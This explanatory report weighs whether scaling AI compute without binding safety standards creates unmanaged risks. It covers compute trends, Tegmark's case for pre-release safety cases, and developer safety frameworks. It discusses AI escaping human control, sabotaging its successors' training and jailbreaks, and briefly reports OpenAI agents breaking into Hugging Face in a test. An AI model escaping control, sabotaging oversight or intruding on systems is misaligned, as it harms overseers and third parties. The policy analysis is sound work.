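# Does scaling AI compute without safety standards create unmanaged social and economic risks?

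## What scaling compute means and what the claim asserts

Scaling, in artificial intelligence, means making models more capable by using more computing power ("compute"), more data and more parameters. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have relied on it to build the general-purpose models behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Critics say that these models' abilities now grow faster than anyone can predict or control, that people who had no say suffer much of the harm, and that governments should set binding safety standards before the companies scale further. These are separate claims, and some could be true even if others are false.

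A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the function. Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion of them. To set their values, a training program feeds the model text, compares its prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It does this over trillions of tokens. Developers don't write the resulting abilities by hand, so they have to test a finished model to find out what it can do.

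### What the compute buys

Pretraining is this prediction exercise run on an enormous body of text. Developers track it by the loss, the model's average prediction error on text held back from training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss measures how well the raw model compresses the information in text, and that developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate loss to compute, data or parameters. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures for the company's own models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. On a logarithmic scale where lower is better, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's newest models score below 0.8.

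Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks such as a maths problem or a piece of software, a checker scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. According to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the nonprofit AI research institute Epoch AI, most language models got about 100 times more compute in pretraining than in all later training, including reinforcement learning, until researchers developed "reasoning" models around September 2024. The new techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and still reach the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pretraining plus $2 million of later training achieves what used to take $200 million plus $2 million. Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure rough because it rests on limited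 data and varies with the test.

Kaplan's own comparison also suggests that models can become more capable without a better pretraining loss. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report by IT之家 on his post, lists almost identical pretraining losses for OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 (0.904, 0.904 and 0.902), but scores of 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. Reinforcement learning probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since o1 and o3 also use more compute when answering.

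The remaining use of compute is running the finished model, which engineers call inference. A model performs about two calculations per parameter for every token it produces, so writing 10,000 tokens of working before it answers takes about a hundred times the compute of answering in 100. The extra working often improves answers to hard problems. Figures for training compute exclude it, which makes total compute harder to track. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for inference.

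All of this counts as scaling, and the balance between the parts keeps changing. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi reads OpenAI's series as evidence that almost all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from stages after pretraining, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Overall progress also sped up. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

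### How much compute, and how fast it has grown

Training compute is the total number of calculations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A standard rule of thumb gives the amount:

C ≈ 6ND

In the approximation C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, N counts only that fraction. Epoch AI estimates that training Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (38 followed by 24 zeros). Dividing that by six and by 405 billion parameters gives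 about 15.6 trillion training tokens.

When a developer keeps N and D secret, analysts can estimate training compute from the hardware used. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million hours of Nvidia H100 chip time to train Grok 4. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common in training, so that much chip time would give about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP at full speed. Real training runs fall well short of this maximum because chips spend time waiting for data, and Epoch AI estimates the total at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

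| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Training hardware and duration |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Parameters and tokens |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Training time, hardware, company statements |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Company statements, scaled up from Grok-3 |

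The AI news site Transformer estimates in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that an ordinary laptop would need about 30 million years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP. Training Grok 4 took about half that much compute.

Training compute grew by a factor of 24 from GPT-4 to Grok 4, a span of two years and four months, which is closer to fourfold growth a year than fivefold. The usual figure of fivefold comes from the trend across the top five models since 2020, and Epoch AI gives it a 90% interval of four to six. At that rate training compute doubles every 5.2 months, and it has grown about ten-thousandfold since 2020. Higher spending explains most of the growth. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training grows about 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar about 1.5-fold, which together give roughly fivefold growth. Developers have also lengthened their training runs by a factor of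 about 1.4 a year. That can't continue much further, because Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, a limit the trend reaches around 2027.

These numbers are less precise than they look. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI infers a model's compute from its test scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The figures also cover only the final training run. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments, so a new model's final run can use less compute than its predecessor's even when its development used more in total. Epoch AI thinks this probably happened with GPT-5.

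There seems to be no public estimate of comparable quality for the closed models of 2026, whose developers keep their parameters and training details private, though outsiders have made guesses. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used far less. The pseudonymous forum writer backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that an Anthropic employee confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replies in the same thread that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models. Even so, Anthropic says that some of the models below 10²⁶ FLOP advanced the frontier when they came out. Those models used less than a fifth of the compute of Grok 4, a 2025 model.

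If better methods can advance the frontier with a fifth of the compute, then training compute is an incomplete measure of what worries the critics, and a law that uses a compute threshold to identify dangerous models may miss some of them. Compute still matters, because developers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. "Scaling compute" makes most sense as a name for that whole build-up, including the single large training run that is its most visible part.

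### Evaluations, safety frameworks and safety standards

People often use "evaluation", "internal policy" and "binding standard" interchangeably, which makes the dispute hard to follow. The approval of medicines shows the difference. A clinical trial is an evaluation because it measures what a drug does. A drug company may also have an internal policy on which side effects will make it halt a trial, which it wrote and can change. Only the law is a binding standard, and it forbids the company to sell the drug until a regulator has looked at the evidence and approved it.

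An AI evaluation might have a model attack a simulated computer network and count how often it breaks in. A safety framework is the developer's own published policy for responding to the result, such as adding stronger safeguards above a certain success rate. A safety standard states a requirement and a way to check it, and it is binding if the law enforces it. In September 2026, the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord has internal and external auditors assess safety but is voluntary rather than legally binding. Bills now circulating in the US Congress would set federal safety standards and require continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

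The comparison with medicine is weak on testing. A drug regulator can ask for a randomised trial with an outcome agreed on beforehand. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert report requested by California's governor, finds that AI lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. A legislature could therefore require AI tests that provide little useful information.

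### Three claims in one

The critics' argument first asserts that AI capability grows faster than people's ability to predict and control it, so evidence about either rate is relevant. On prediction, Pachocki concedes in OpenAI's post that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of loss. On capability, Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI does far worse on real work than benchmarks and popular forecasts imply. If he is right, capability is growing more slowly than many people fear, but it could still be growing faster than people's ability to control it.

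The next part of the claim is that this growth causes social and economic harm. The harm is largely what economists call an externality, meaning that it falls on people who take no part in the decision. This part doesn't depend on the claim about speed, since a data centre that raises its neighbours' electricity bills does so however predictable its model is. Harm from AI counts here only if faster scaling produces more of it than slower scaling would have. For example, a scam email doesn't count if a swindler could have written it just as convincingly with a small, old model.

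Finally, the critics assert that existing institutions do not manage the harm. In this report, a risk is unmanaged when no identified party has both the duty and the means to measure and reduce it. This does not depend on the size of the risk. Aviation risks, for example, are large but well managed.

Developers of frontier AI have most of the means to manage its risks: they hold the models, the logs and the off switch. Outsiders have much less. Anthropic introduces its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* by saying that the world can't see what goes on inside AI labs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had more access than most outsiders. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it examined confidential evidence on how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and it could publish its highest-level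 conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. So METR had a good part of the means, on Anthropic's terms, and its readers can't check its reasoning.

Duty is more contested. Some risks already fall to an existing authority, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend reviewing those powers to find the real gaps. For other risks, the only commitment is the developer's own promise, which the developer can withdraw. The parties disagree largely about how far such a promise counts as a duty.

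Even if all three assertions are true, new standards could still be a mistake, because they might measure the wrong thing or be impossible to enforce. That leaves room for three positions. Critics such as Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, want binding safety standards in force before anyone scales further. Developers hold that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argues in an essay that thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. They conclude that a careful company can go on scaling under its own safety framework. Opponents of new standards hold that regulation would hobble an industry that the United States needs for its economy and for competition with other countries. They include President Trump, who favours "self-policing", according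 to AP.

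## The critics' case: binding safety standards before further scaling

Max Tegmark argues for binding standards in four steps. AI companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at everything. Nobody can show that such systems would stay under human control. Competition stops any one company from waiting until someone can show this. The state must therefore set standards that a company has to meet before it releases a model, as it does for medicines and restaurants. Some people reject only the last step, while others already disagree with the first.

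### Tegmark's four steps

The evidence for the first step is mostly the companies' own announcements. According to the preamble of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, many leading AI companies say their goal for the coming decade is to build superintelligence, meaning AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Tegmark believes them, and in a July 2026 Democracy Now! interview, *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, he describes a point at which AI is better than any employee at building AI, so that each model quickly creates the next. He says that if AI also had robot bodies, people might lose control over what happens on Earth.

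Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks the word "superintelligence" is too vague to use in a law. He debated Tegmark in late 2025, in an episode The Cognitive Revolution published as *Superintelligence*. Ball said he expects that by roughly 2030 a system will exist that has largely solved mathematics, writes better code than any human and speeds up AI research, without posing the risks Tegmark worries about. So he and Tegmark have fairly similar expectations of what AI will be able to do, but they disagree about whether it will remain a tool.

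Tegmark says that people are closer to knowing how to build superintelligence than how to control it. He often illustrates the danger with a zoo, where the humans are outside the cages because they are the smarter species. The analogy is weak, since tigers didn't design humans, test them or hold an off switch. But the argument doesn't depend on it, because the later steps put the burden of proof on the company. It is enough that no company can currently demonstrate control, and even someone who puts the chance of losing control at 2% can agree with that.

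The third step in the argument explains why the companies don't wait. Tegmark told the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman are trapped, in an interview that L'Italiano's *«L'Ai è già fuori controllo»* (2026) reposted on 31 October. According to Newsbomb's *«Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη είναι ήδη εκτός ελέγχου»*, he reasons that Musk, Altman, Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all seem convinced that the technology could be extremely dangerous, and that none of them trusts the others with it for that reason. Tegmark compares them to characters in a Greek tragedy who understand the curse but can't break it. On this argument, the rest of the world has to step in.

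In the same interview he says that AI is "already out of control". He appears to mean the race between the companies, not that AI systems have permanently escaped their operators. Each claim needs its own evidence.

If competition traps companies, it might also trap countries, and national standards would then fail for the same reason company promises do. In the debate, Tegmark answers that there are two races. One is for economic and military dominance, which a country wins by building powerful tools that it controls. The other is to be first to release a superintelligence that nobody controls, which he calls a suicide race. He expects China's leaders to stay out of the second race because the Communist Party would not let a Chinese company build something that could overthrow it. His prediction assumes that the government can recognise such a system before a company finishes it.

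In EFE's *En EEUU, la inteligencia artificial está menos regulada que un bocadillo*, an interview at Davos in January 2026, Tegmark says that Americans regulate AI less than sandwiches. He points out that a US shop can't sell sandwiches until a health inspector has checked its kitchen, but it could legally sell a superintelligence. The next day, at a public discussion transcribed in Digital Watch's *Town Hall* (2026), he asked governments to end this "corporate welfare" and treat AI like any other industry, with binding safety standards.

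The slogan is a slight exaggeration. Ball points out that a developer is liable in civil law if its model kills someone or destroys property, and that several companies already face such lawsuits over their chatbots. Tegmark is still right on the narrower point that liability applies after the harm and no American authority has to approve a model before its release.

Tegmark proposes that the company present a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Experts with no money at stake would judge it. As with drugs, the requirements would rise with the plausible danger, from very little for translation software to a great deal for a system that designs proteins or DNA. The law would name the outcomes that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and the company would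 have to show that its product won't cause them. Tegmark would be happy to begin with a single requirement, that the company show its product won't overthrow the government.

He also thinks standards would shift effort inside the companies toward safety. By his rough estimate, leading AI developers spend about 1% of their budgets on safety, far less than drug makers spend on clinical trials. A drug maker's safety staff help it reach the market first, because only an approved drug earns money. He argues that under similar rules, safety researchers at AI companies would no longer seem to be slowing their colleagues down.

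### From a six-month pause to a conditional ban

The demand has changed since 2023. In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that Tegmark organised. It called for a six-month pause in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, and warned of an "out-of-control race" to build minds that nobody could reliably control. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak.

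The pause did not happen. Tegmark said six months later that he had never expected the letter to stop the companies, and that many of their leaders had privately wanted a pause but could not pause alone. Musk founded xAI the same year. By July 2025 it had released Grok 4, which took far more compute to train than GPT-4.

The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* followed on 22 October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. More than 70,000 people have signed. Supporters include the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

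The letter's pause would have lasted six months, after which the companies could have carried on even if nobody had learned anything. The statement's prohibition has no end date and could be lifted only with both scientific consensus and public support. The statement names nobody to decide when either condition has been met.

The statement also forbids less than the letter, which would have stopped work on the next generation of models. The statement forbids only superintelligence, which does not exist yet, so a company could comply and keep increasing its training compute until someone decided that the next model was too close to superintelligence. Ball objects that in practice a law would have to draw the line at a particular model, for example by allowing GPT-6 and forbidding GPT-7. Ball also argues that researchers would have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to find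 out whether it was safe, and that whoever had permission to do so would hold a monopoly.

Tegmark says the statement was deliberately vague. It was meant to show that many people oppose the race, and lawyers could draft the rules once the political will existed. The signatories had very different reasons for opposing it. According to Tegmark, loss of control was central for Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, while many religious leaders objected on grounds of human dignity. Such a coalition can agree on a short statement more easily than on the text of a law. When Ball pressed him, Tegmark said the law needn't mention superintelligence at all and described safety standards instead.

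### The Compton constant

Tegmark wants the companies to calculate the risk as a number, which he named after Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the American atomic bomb. Before the first test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might set off a runaway fusion reaction. According to News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a copy of a Guardian report, Compton said in 1959 that he had approved the test after calculating the odds of such a reaction at slightly less than one in three million.

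In a 2025 paper, Tegmark and three of his students at MIT recommended that developers calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. PC Gamer quotes Tegmark as saying, "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". He wants several companies to agree on the figure because he thinks a shared estimate would create political pressure for safety rules.

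If losing control meant the death of all eight billion people alive, the one-in-three-million odds that Compton said he had accepted would amount to about 2,700 expected deaths. Even a 1% chance would amount to 80 million, about 30,000 times as many.

Existing estimates differ too widely to serve this purpose. In the debate, Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if the United States continued to have no equivalent of a drug regulator for AI. He was otherwise fairly optimistic, because he expects governments to act. Ball put the chance of a disaster on the scale of human extinction at 0.01%, and later wrote that he had made up the figure on the spot because he considers the whole concept unserious. They weren't answering quite the same question, but a difference of about 9,000-fold is hard to explain by definitions.

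Compton's colleagues could work from measured properties of atomic nuclei. There is no comparable theory of how a superintelligence would behave, so a published Compton constant would mostly reflect its author's assumptions. Publishing it would still be useful because outsiders could challenge those assumptions, which they can't do with a chief executive's good feeling. But a company that calculates its own constant has an incentive to choose favorable assumptions, so the number would need the same independent checking as the safety case.

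### Why a rational company would proceed anyway

Tegmark's account of the companies doesn't require anyone in them to be reckless. According to the economics of externalities, a company that calculates its own risk correctly can still profit from a release that imposes larger expected losses on others. Suppose releasing a model earns the company 10 and adds a 1% chance of an accident that would cost 10,000. The company would bear only 500 of that, because 500 is all it has to lose. Its expected loss is therefore 5, which is less than it earns, while the expected loss to everyone else is 95.

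The company's expected cost is 5 (1% of 500). It earns 10, so it expects to gain 5 and releases the model. Society's expected cost is 100 (1% of 10,000). If the company's earnings are the only benefit, society as a whole has an expected loss of 90.

With the same numbers, the release is worthwhile for the company as long as the chance of an accident is below 2%, since 2% of 500 is 10. For society, it is worthwhile only below 0.1%. If the chance is between those two figures, a company that faithfully serves its owners will go ahead with the release even though it harms everyone else on balance.

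The same gap affects safety spending. If a safeguard cost 4 and halved the chance of an accident, it would save society 50 in expected losses but the company only 2.5, so the company wouldn't buy it.

Competition makes this worse. Suppose a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, and the risk is the same whether one company releases or both do. A company that holds back gives up its 10 and prevents nothing, even if it cares about the full 10,000. But a rule that binds both companies removes the whole expected loss.

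Making a company pay for all the damage it causes aligns its interests with society's only if it can pay. This works for small accidents, but a company worth 500 cannot pay 10,000, and after human extinction there would be no lawsuits. Ball generally prefers liability to prior approval, but he gives the example of a model that helps someone cause a pandemic that does $100 trillion of damage. The lawsuits would bankrupt OpenAI and still leave most of the harm uncompensated. He agrees that liability is generally a poor solution for such extreme risks.

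The example is only as good as its inputs, and I would be misleading to call them estimates of anything real.

With a 0.01% chance of an accident, society's expected cost falls to 1 and the release is a good idea. The example also leaves out benefits to other people. If the model led to medicines worth 150 to patients, society would gain from the release even with a 1% risk. But the example does show that a company's willingness to proceed is very weak evidence that the risk is worth taking for everyone else.

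### Risk without consent

Some critics would object even if the expected benefits were larger than the expected harm. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) asks the reader to imagine a taxi that reaches a bridge just as it begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, including the passenger's two closest relatives. Any sane passenger would refuse. For these critics, AI developers act worse than the driver because they don't ask the people they put at risk.

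Consent is a separate matter from expected value. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient, however good the odds. On this view, AI developers do wrong by exposing billions of people to a risk of death they never accepted, even if the gamble turns out well. The Future of Life Institute made the same complaint when it launched its statement, accusing the companies of proceeding without "broad public consent". Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* had already argued in 2023 that a handful of chief executives had decided on everyone's behalf that such systems should exist.

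Taken strictly, the consent principle would forbid driving and flying, since every driver imposes a small risk of death on pedestrians who never agreed to it, and every airline does the same to people on the ground. Societies accept these risks because they are small, most people also benefit, and a public authority makes the rules. Critics say no public authority does this for AI. The consent argument is therefore a good reason for public institutions to decide how much risk is acceptable, but it doesn't show that they should choose a ban.

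In a September 2026 survey by AP and the research centre NORC, 64% of US adults said AI is developing too fast, 27% said its pace is about right and 8% said it is too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans said the pace is too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found almost the same overall share, 63%, in February.

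Evidence that people want to stop AI, rather than just thinking it moves too fast, comes mainly from campaigners. The Future of Life Institute's own survey (2025) found that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until someone proves it safe. Tegmark often goes further and says that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The blogger Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports that 64% agreed with the statement in its polling and 5% favoured the status quo. Tegmark probably reached 95% by counting everyone outside that 5% as opponents, including the 31% who took neither position.

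All of these polls are also American. If the risk falls on everyone, Americans can't consent to it or refuse it for the rest of the world.

### What different critics want

Hinton signed the statement, but his practical proposal is close to Tegmark's standards. In a Guardian interview reported in Libero's *L'IA rischia di diventare una nuova Chernobyl*, he calls for a body like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Before releasing a model, companies would have to give this body solid statistical evidence that the model does more good than harm. He also supports an intergovernmental plan for mandatory tests of frontier models. He still thinks AI could lead to a wonderful future. He predicts disasters in 2026 or 2027, such as a large blackout, but expects people to recover from them.

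Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, is at least as alarmed. He told AP that the companies' pursuit of superintelligence is comparable to Russian roulette. His remedies rely more on engineering. In ERR's *TI pioneer*, an Estonian interview, he worries about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and strip of safeguards. Since nobody can stop software from spreading, he wants manufacturers to build permanent safety locks into the chips. He also wants a cryptographic off switch that a misbehaving model could neither crack nor escape by copying itself. An approval process alone couldn't control copies already in circulation.

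Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton for work on deep learning, also signed the statement. Tegmark counts both men among those who fear that much smarter machines would take control. A signatory can support the prohibition and still favour Hinton's regulator, Russell's locks or both for everything short of superintelligence.

Irreplaceable, an advocacy group that began a seven-figure campaign in December 2026, goes much further by calling for a halt to all frontier AI development. It models itself on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, says a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. The proposal revives the 2023 letter's idea of a pause and, unlike the *Statement on Superintelligence*, would stop the companies' frontier work at once. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, which would remain in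 force even if there were a scientific consensus that it could be built safely.

Critics at the other end want enforceable rules but no ban. Nat Purser's organisation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, supports mandatory independent audits for every frontier developer, in which a body that the developer doesn't control checks its safety claims and practices. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,100 scientists and senior AI company employees made a more modest request. They asked for the means to "deliberately pace" frontier development if that became necessary, but didn't say when anyone should use them.

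Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, doubts that standards for models would address the main problem. At the Davos discussion, she argued that today's AI grew out of monopolies in data and computing infrastructure, and that the important question is who decides how and on whom companies use it. Even if a model passed every safety test, the same people could still hold that power.

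### How far the drug analogy holds

Tegmark and Hinton both compare AI regulation to drug approval. The comparison is appealing because drug approval puts the burden of proof on the company and relies on independent judges, and the industry still makes plenty of money. But a drug has a defined use, so a company can test a blood-pressure pill on people with high blood pressure, at a fixed dose, and measure their blood pressure. If it tests 3,000 patients, it has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand.

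A general model has no such list of uses. The same model writes school essays, repairs software and advises on chemistry, and its users keep finding new applications. Deliberate misuse is harder to catch by sampling than a side effect, because an attacker looks for the one request that gets past the safeguards. Loss of control is even harder to test for, because nobody can try a superintelligence on a small group of volunteers without risking harm to people outside the group.

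Ball argues that regulators would face the same difficulty. An aviation authority, he says, asks a manufacturer for specific statements about turbines and other parts, which it can check, rather than proof that its aeroplane will never crash. He asks what the equivalent statements about a general model would be. A regulator with authority over everything such a model does might also reject a useful one because it threatened jobs. He argues that even the medical system has locked in old assumptions, because it tests average effects in large populations while modern cancer treatments increasingly need to fit one patient.

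The critics reply that a regulator can define harms without defining uses. It can ask whether a model gives a novice working instructions for a biological weapon without knowing every purpose of the model. It also doesn't need to know how a harm would come about. Tegmark and Hinton both use the example of thalidomide, a drug for nausea in pregnancy that caused severe birth defects. Key4biz's *Il premio Nobel Geoffrey Hinton e il rischio di una "Chernobyl AI"* reports that Hinton uses it to show why lawsuits after the event aren't enough. The drug's makers didn't foresee the defects, and nobody understood the mechanism, but the FDA withheld approval because it found the safety evidence inadequate. This spared the United States most of the harm that Europe suffered.

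This reply is convincing for dangers that someone can describe and test. Ball himself says that if the critics could turn their worry into a credible test, the companies would probably run it without a law. The reply is much less convincing for loss of control, where no accepted test exists. Tegmark answers that a company that can't make its safety case shouldn't release the system. For the most powerful class of AI, then, his standards would amount to a ban until the science improves. He accepts this, and would rather wait 20 years for a safe superintelligence than get an unsafe one in three.

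The analogy with drug approval has another weakness, which seems to trouble the critics less than it should. Drug approval mainly controls sales, but a dangerous AI system can do damage before anyone sells it. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test, a check before release would have come too late. Restaurant inspection fits a little better, because the inspector examines the kitchen and not each sandwich, much as an auditor would examine a developer's practices. Two of Tegmark's less famous comparisons fit best. He notes that a nuclear operator must show that a meltdown is sufficiently unlikely before it gets permission to start building, and that biologists need approval before they begin some experiments with dangerous viruses. If the critics want standards before further scaling, they need similar rules that cover training and internal use as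 well as release.

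## The developers' case: scaling under company safety rules

The leading AI developers accept that a more dangerous model needs stronger safeguards. They disagree with Tegmark about who should write the rules and who should judge whether a company has kept them. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar ones. The developers argue that a company with such a framework can keep scaling because it will notice when a model becomes dangerous and act in time. By the end of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive no longer thought such a framework was enough.

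### From a threshold to a decision

A framework starts with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The second concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses it if it can replace one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The third covers systems with enough access and independence to commit serious sabotage, for example by manipulating how the company trains their successors. The fourth covers AI that automates research, above all research on AI.

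That last threshold shows how hard it is to define a danger in advance. Anthropic will consider it crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both their compute and the efficiency of their methods in a year, which gives a ninefold gain. Doubled progress would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in the same time.

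Anthropic revised this threshold in July so that a model would not cross it if AI tools sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it by as much. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic decides whether "drastically faster" means twice as fast, and some of its strictest obligations depend on that decision.

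The next step is to test the model, but Anthropic's account of its February rewrite (2026) explains why the results often don't show whether the risk is high or low. Its models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high, either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end.

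Safeguards take effect when a model crosses a threshold or may have crossed it. In May 2025, Anthropic activated a set of protections called ASL-3 as a precaution because it could not rule out the danger from biological weapons. Programs called classifiers screen users' requests and the model's answers, and block dangerous requests. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around the safeguards, known as "jailbreaks", and has security measures against the theft of the model's parameters.

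At Anthropic, staff write a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the report is adequate and what the company may do next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission. The board and the trust must approve the report only if a major part of the case for going ahead is that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

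The same two officers propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Outside review is mandatory only if the trust asks for it, or if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information. The reviewers can publish their disagreements but have no veto.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* follows the same steps with two main levels. In the 2025 version, a model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model is "Critical" if it could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide.

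Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" and uses tests meant to give early warning that a model is approaching one. When a model reaches a level, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. The rules now also apply to some internal use, as OpenAI's Critical level does, so company frameworks can cover dangers that a check before release would miss.

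### Why a careful company would keep going

The argument for continuing begins with the benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. If he is right, delay also kills people, and they have no more say than the people AI puts at risk. This is a serious reply to the argument from consent, but it depends on a forecast by someone whose company sells the technology. It is also strongest when the danger is small, because a delay would postpone the cures, while a large enough catastrophe would prevent them altogether.

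The developers also say that safety research needs powerful models. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He writes that using them to study the dangers of advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models extremely useful for such research. Although this is a good reason not to have paused in 2023, it is a weak reason to keep scaling now. Researchers will always have something new to learn from the next generation of models, so a company could use the same argument forever.

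The main argument is about competitors. Anthropic says that if a careful company stops while others go on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that a careful company can improve its rivals through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Thousands of candidates have gone through Anthropic's recruitment, and many joined because of some responsible practice. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down about that practice, and says those companies become much more interested in it after a few such conversations.

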